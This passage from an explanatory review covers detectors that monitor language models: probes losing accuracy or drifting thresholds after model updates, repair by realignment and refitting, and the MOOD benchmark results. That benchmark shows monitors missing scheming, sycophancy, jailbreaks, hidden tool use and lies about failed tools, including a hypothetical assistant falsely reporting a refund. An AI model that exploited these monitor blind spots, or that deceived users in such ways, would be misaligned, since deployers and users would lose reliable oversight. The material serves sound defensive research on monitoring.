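The personal-data probes lost at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons. The figure was 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for XSTest. Duan suggests that a detail such as a phone number in otherwise ordinary text may lie along a direction in which hidden states vary little, so a small shift could hide it. Training some of the adapters also changed how the model handles personal data.

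That second reason can't be the full explanation, because safety adapters degraded these probes about as much. Retraining a behaviour also doesn't always break its detector, since the adapter trained on refusals left the XSTest probes nearly unchanged. The personal-data probes also started from a median AUROC of only 0.85, so a smaller drop was enough to take them below 0.70.

#### Predicting and repairing the damage

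Duan trained predictors to estimate how much AUROC a probe loses when the model is updated. They use facts known before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer and the distance between the classes. For an unseen family of updates, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model the advantage was small, 0.67 against 0.64, as might be expected with only two models to learn from. The predictions are good enough to decide which probes to test first, but not to replace the tests.

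The repair needs no new labels. The deployer runs the same prompts through the old and the updated model and fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new hidden state $h'$ back to the old one. The old probe then scores the mapped state:

$$s = w_0 + w^\top A h'$$

This repaired all 111 damaged cases that Duan tried it on. Success meant recovering half the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70, which is a lenient standard. The personal-data probes, however, returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of old and new states.

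### Probes that survived heavier training

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest using four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which had been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from its base model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

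The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

A rotation of 35 degrees costs less than one might expect. Suppose the two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUROC of the best probe is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that points $\theta$ degrees away from the best direction keeps only a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance, so

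$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{old probe}} = \Phi\big(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{\text{new probe}})\big)$$

In the distilled Llama model, the rotation was 35.1 degrees and a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930, so the formula gives 0.886 for the old probe. The old probe scored 0.897, compared with 0.908 on the base model. It probably scored higher than the formula gives because part of the rotation lay in directions the probe ignores, like the move of (4, −3) above. Across the models, the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", also rotated.

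The thresholds did much worse. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and 38 to 68% when applied to the distilled models. A probe can also keep its accuracy when the model changes without being very accurate. On OR-Bench, the base models' probes scored only 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a text-only classifier.

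### How both studies can be right

The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Tsatsos trained only on XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes were the stable ones, with a median loss of 0.005. Those probes account for only about 50 of Duan's 768 large losses.

The subject of the probe doesn't fully explain this, though. Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, and their ordinary probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC on average after adapter training, according to Shire and Kim (2026) in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

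The choice of token may also affect whether a probe keeps working. Duan took the hidden state at the end of a prompt in chat format, where the last token is normally one of the markers that separate turns. Tsatsos averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites evidence that chat training mostly changes the hidden states at such markers. In Laubrock's own experiments on two models, from the middle layers on, training affected the answer through the positions after the text rather than through the text itself. A probe on the user's own words might therefore keep working for longer, but this is a guess until someone tests both positions on the same updates.

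Tsatsos also picked the best layer, while Duan reported results for six fixed layers. This difference probably explains little, because even the worst layer in Tsatsos's tests lost only 0.030.

### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

Both studies rely mainly on AUROC, whereas Shire and Kim also tested a fixed threshold. They set it to give a 1% false-positive rate, then replaced the model with a later public version. In 11 of 18 tests, the false-positive rate either at least doubled or fell by at least half. But AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes needed attention by Duan's criteria.

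The worst case was the change from Mistral's seven-billion-parameter base model to its chat version, where the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the earlier example with 999,000 harmless conversations, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, because nearly all the scores had gone up.

The next version of the chat model had the opposite effect, reducing false alarms to about a twentieth of their previous rate and detection from 74% to 37%. A deployer who watched only the number of alarms might have mistaken this for an improvement.

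Large shifts were more common in the group of tests that all started from base models (eight of nine) than in the group that nearly all started from chat models (three of nine). The groups also used different prompt formats, which may explain some of the difference. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probe directions were almost identical across the later stages of training (cosine similarity of at least 0.998), but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 or 0.83. It is probably safer to fit a probe to the chat model than to the base model.

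Shire and Kim trained adapters for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the detector's threshold was furthest off after 25, so the amount of training was a poor predictor of the error. The subject of the training data mattered more. Adapters trained on safety data moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than one trained on general instructions.

Shire and Kim reset the threshold using the updated model's scores on 1,000 stored harmless prompts. In all nine tests that started from base models, this brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target. It didn't always restore the detection rate, which ended at 35% for the Mistral chat model, below the original 40%.

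Duan's repair can restore the ranking, but the deployer still has to set a new threshold afterwards. Realignment with a general linear map left the false-positive rate wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and a map restricted to rotations and reflections did so in 13.

### Failures unlike anything in the training set

A detector may also meet a kind of violation that its developers did not anticipate. This is hard to test with existing guard models because their training data already covers most known failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, which introduces the MOOD benchmark, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. The classifiers are fine-tuned language models, not small probes, and their threshold allows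 false alarms on 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

They then added two measures of unfamiliarity. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's hidden states from those of safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case one trained on safe conversations. The combined score is

$$S = S_{\text{classifier}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

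with $\lambda$ as large as possible without lowering the detection of familiar violations. The table shows the percentage of violations caught by a classifier with nine billion parameters.

| Violation | Classifier | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
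| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The paper's averages of 38.8% for the classifier and 45.7% with both measures include the familiar kinds, and they fall to 31% and 39% over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone. If the meal-kit assistant told customers that a failed refund had gone through, none of these detectors would be likely to detect it. Perplexity is weak here because only a few words of such a conversation are unusual, and averaging them with the rest hides them.

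A classifier of 1.5 billion parameters with the best added measures did at least as well as one of 32 billion without them. More varied training data helped only sometimes. Training on the other six kinds of failure clearly improved the detection of hidden tool use and scheming, but for most kinds the gain was about what one would expect from their similarity to kinds already in the training data.

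Adding the distance to the classifier causes false alarms on new kinds of harmless input. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but with the distance added it flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the detection of violations. That rate is still well above the 1% target, and someone has to notice the problem before they can correct it.

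Deliberate optimisation against a known probe can also defeat it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) raise the related concern that a monitor may become unreliable once it is used as a training target.

### What to do after each kind of change

A deployer can prepare for model updates by storing labelled violations and harmless texts from its own traffic. A thousand harmless texts are enough to check a 1% limit on false positives, but a stricter limit needs more. After an update, the deployer runs the stored texts through the new model and checks the detector's false-positive rate, detection rate and AUROC.

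If the AUROC has held, a new threshold may be enough. If it has fallen, refitting on the stored texts is usually simpler than realignment. The old labels remain valid if they describe the text, but not if they record what the old model did. Refitting can help even when the old probe still works. In Tsatsos's tests, a probe fitted to the successor model beat the transferred one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Realignment makes more sense for a deployer that has the probe but not its labelled training data.

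| Change | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The same model in fewer bits | A quick retest, and usually nothing more |
| A new adapter, further fine-tuning or a new version | A full retest and a new threshold, then refitting if the AUROC has fallen |
| An unrelated model | Refitting, with a new choice of layer and threshold |
| New customers, languages or longer texts | A retest on labelled examples from the new use, then a new threshold or refitting |
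| A new kind of violation | New labelled examples and refitting |

A new threshold may not be enough for much longer texts, since probes that averaged over all tokens missed nearly every attack in Google's longest prompts. A sudden drop in alarms is also a reason to retest the detector, even if nobody has announced an update.
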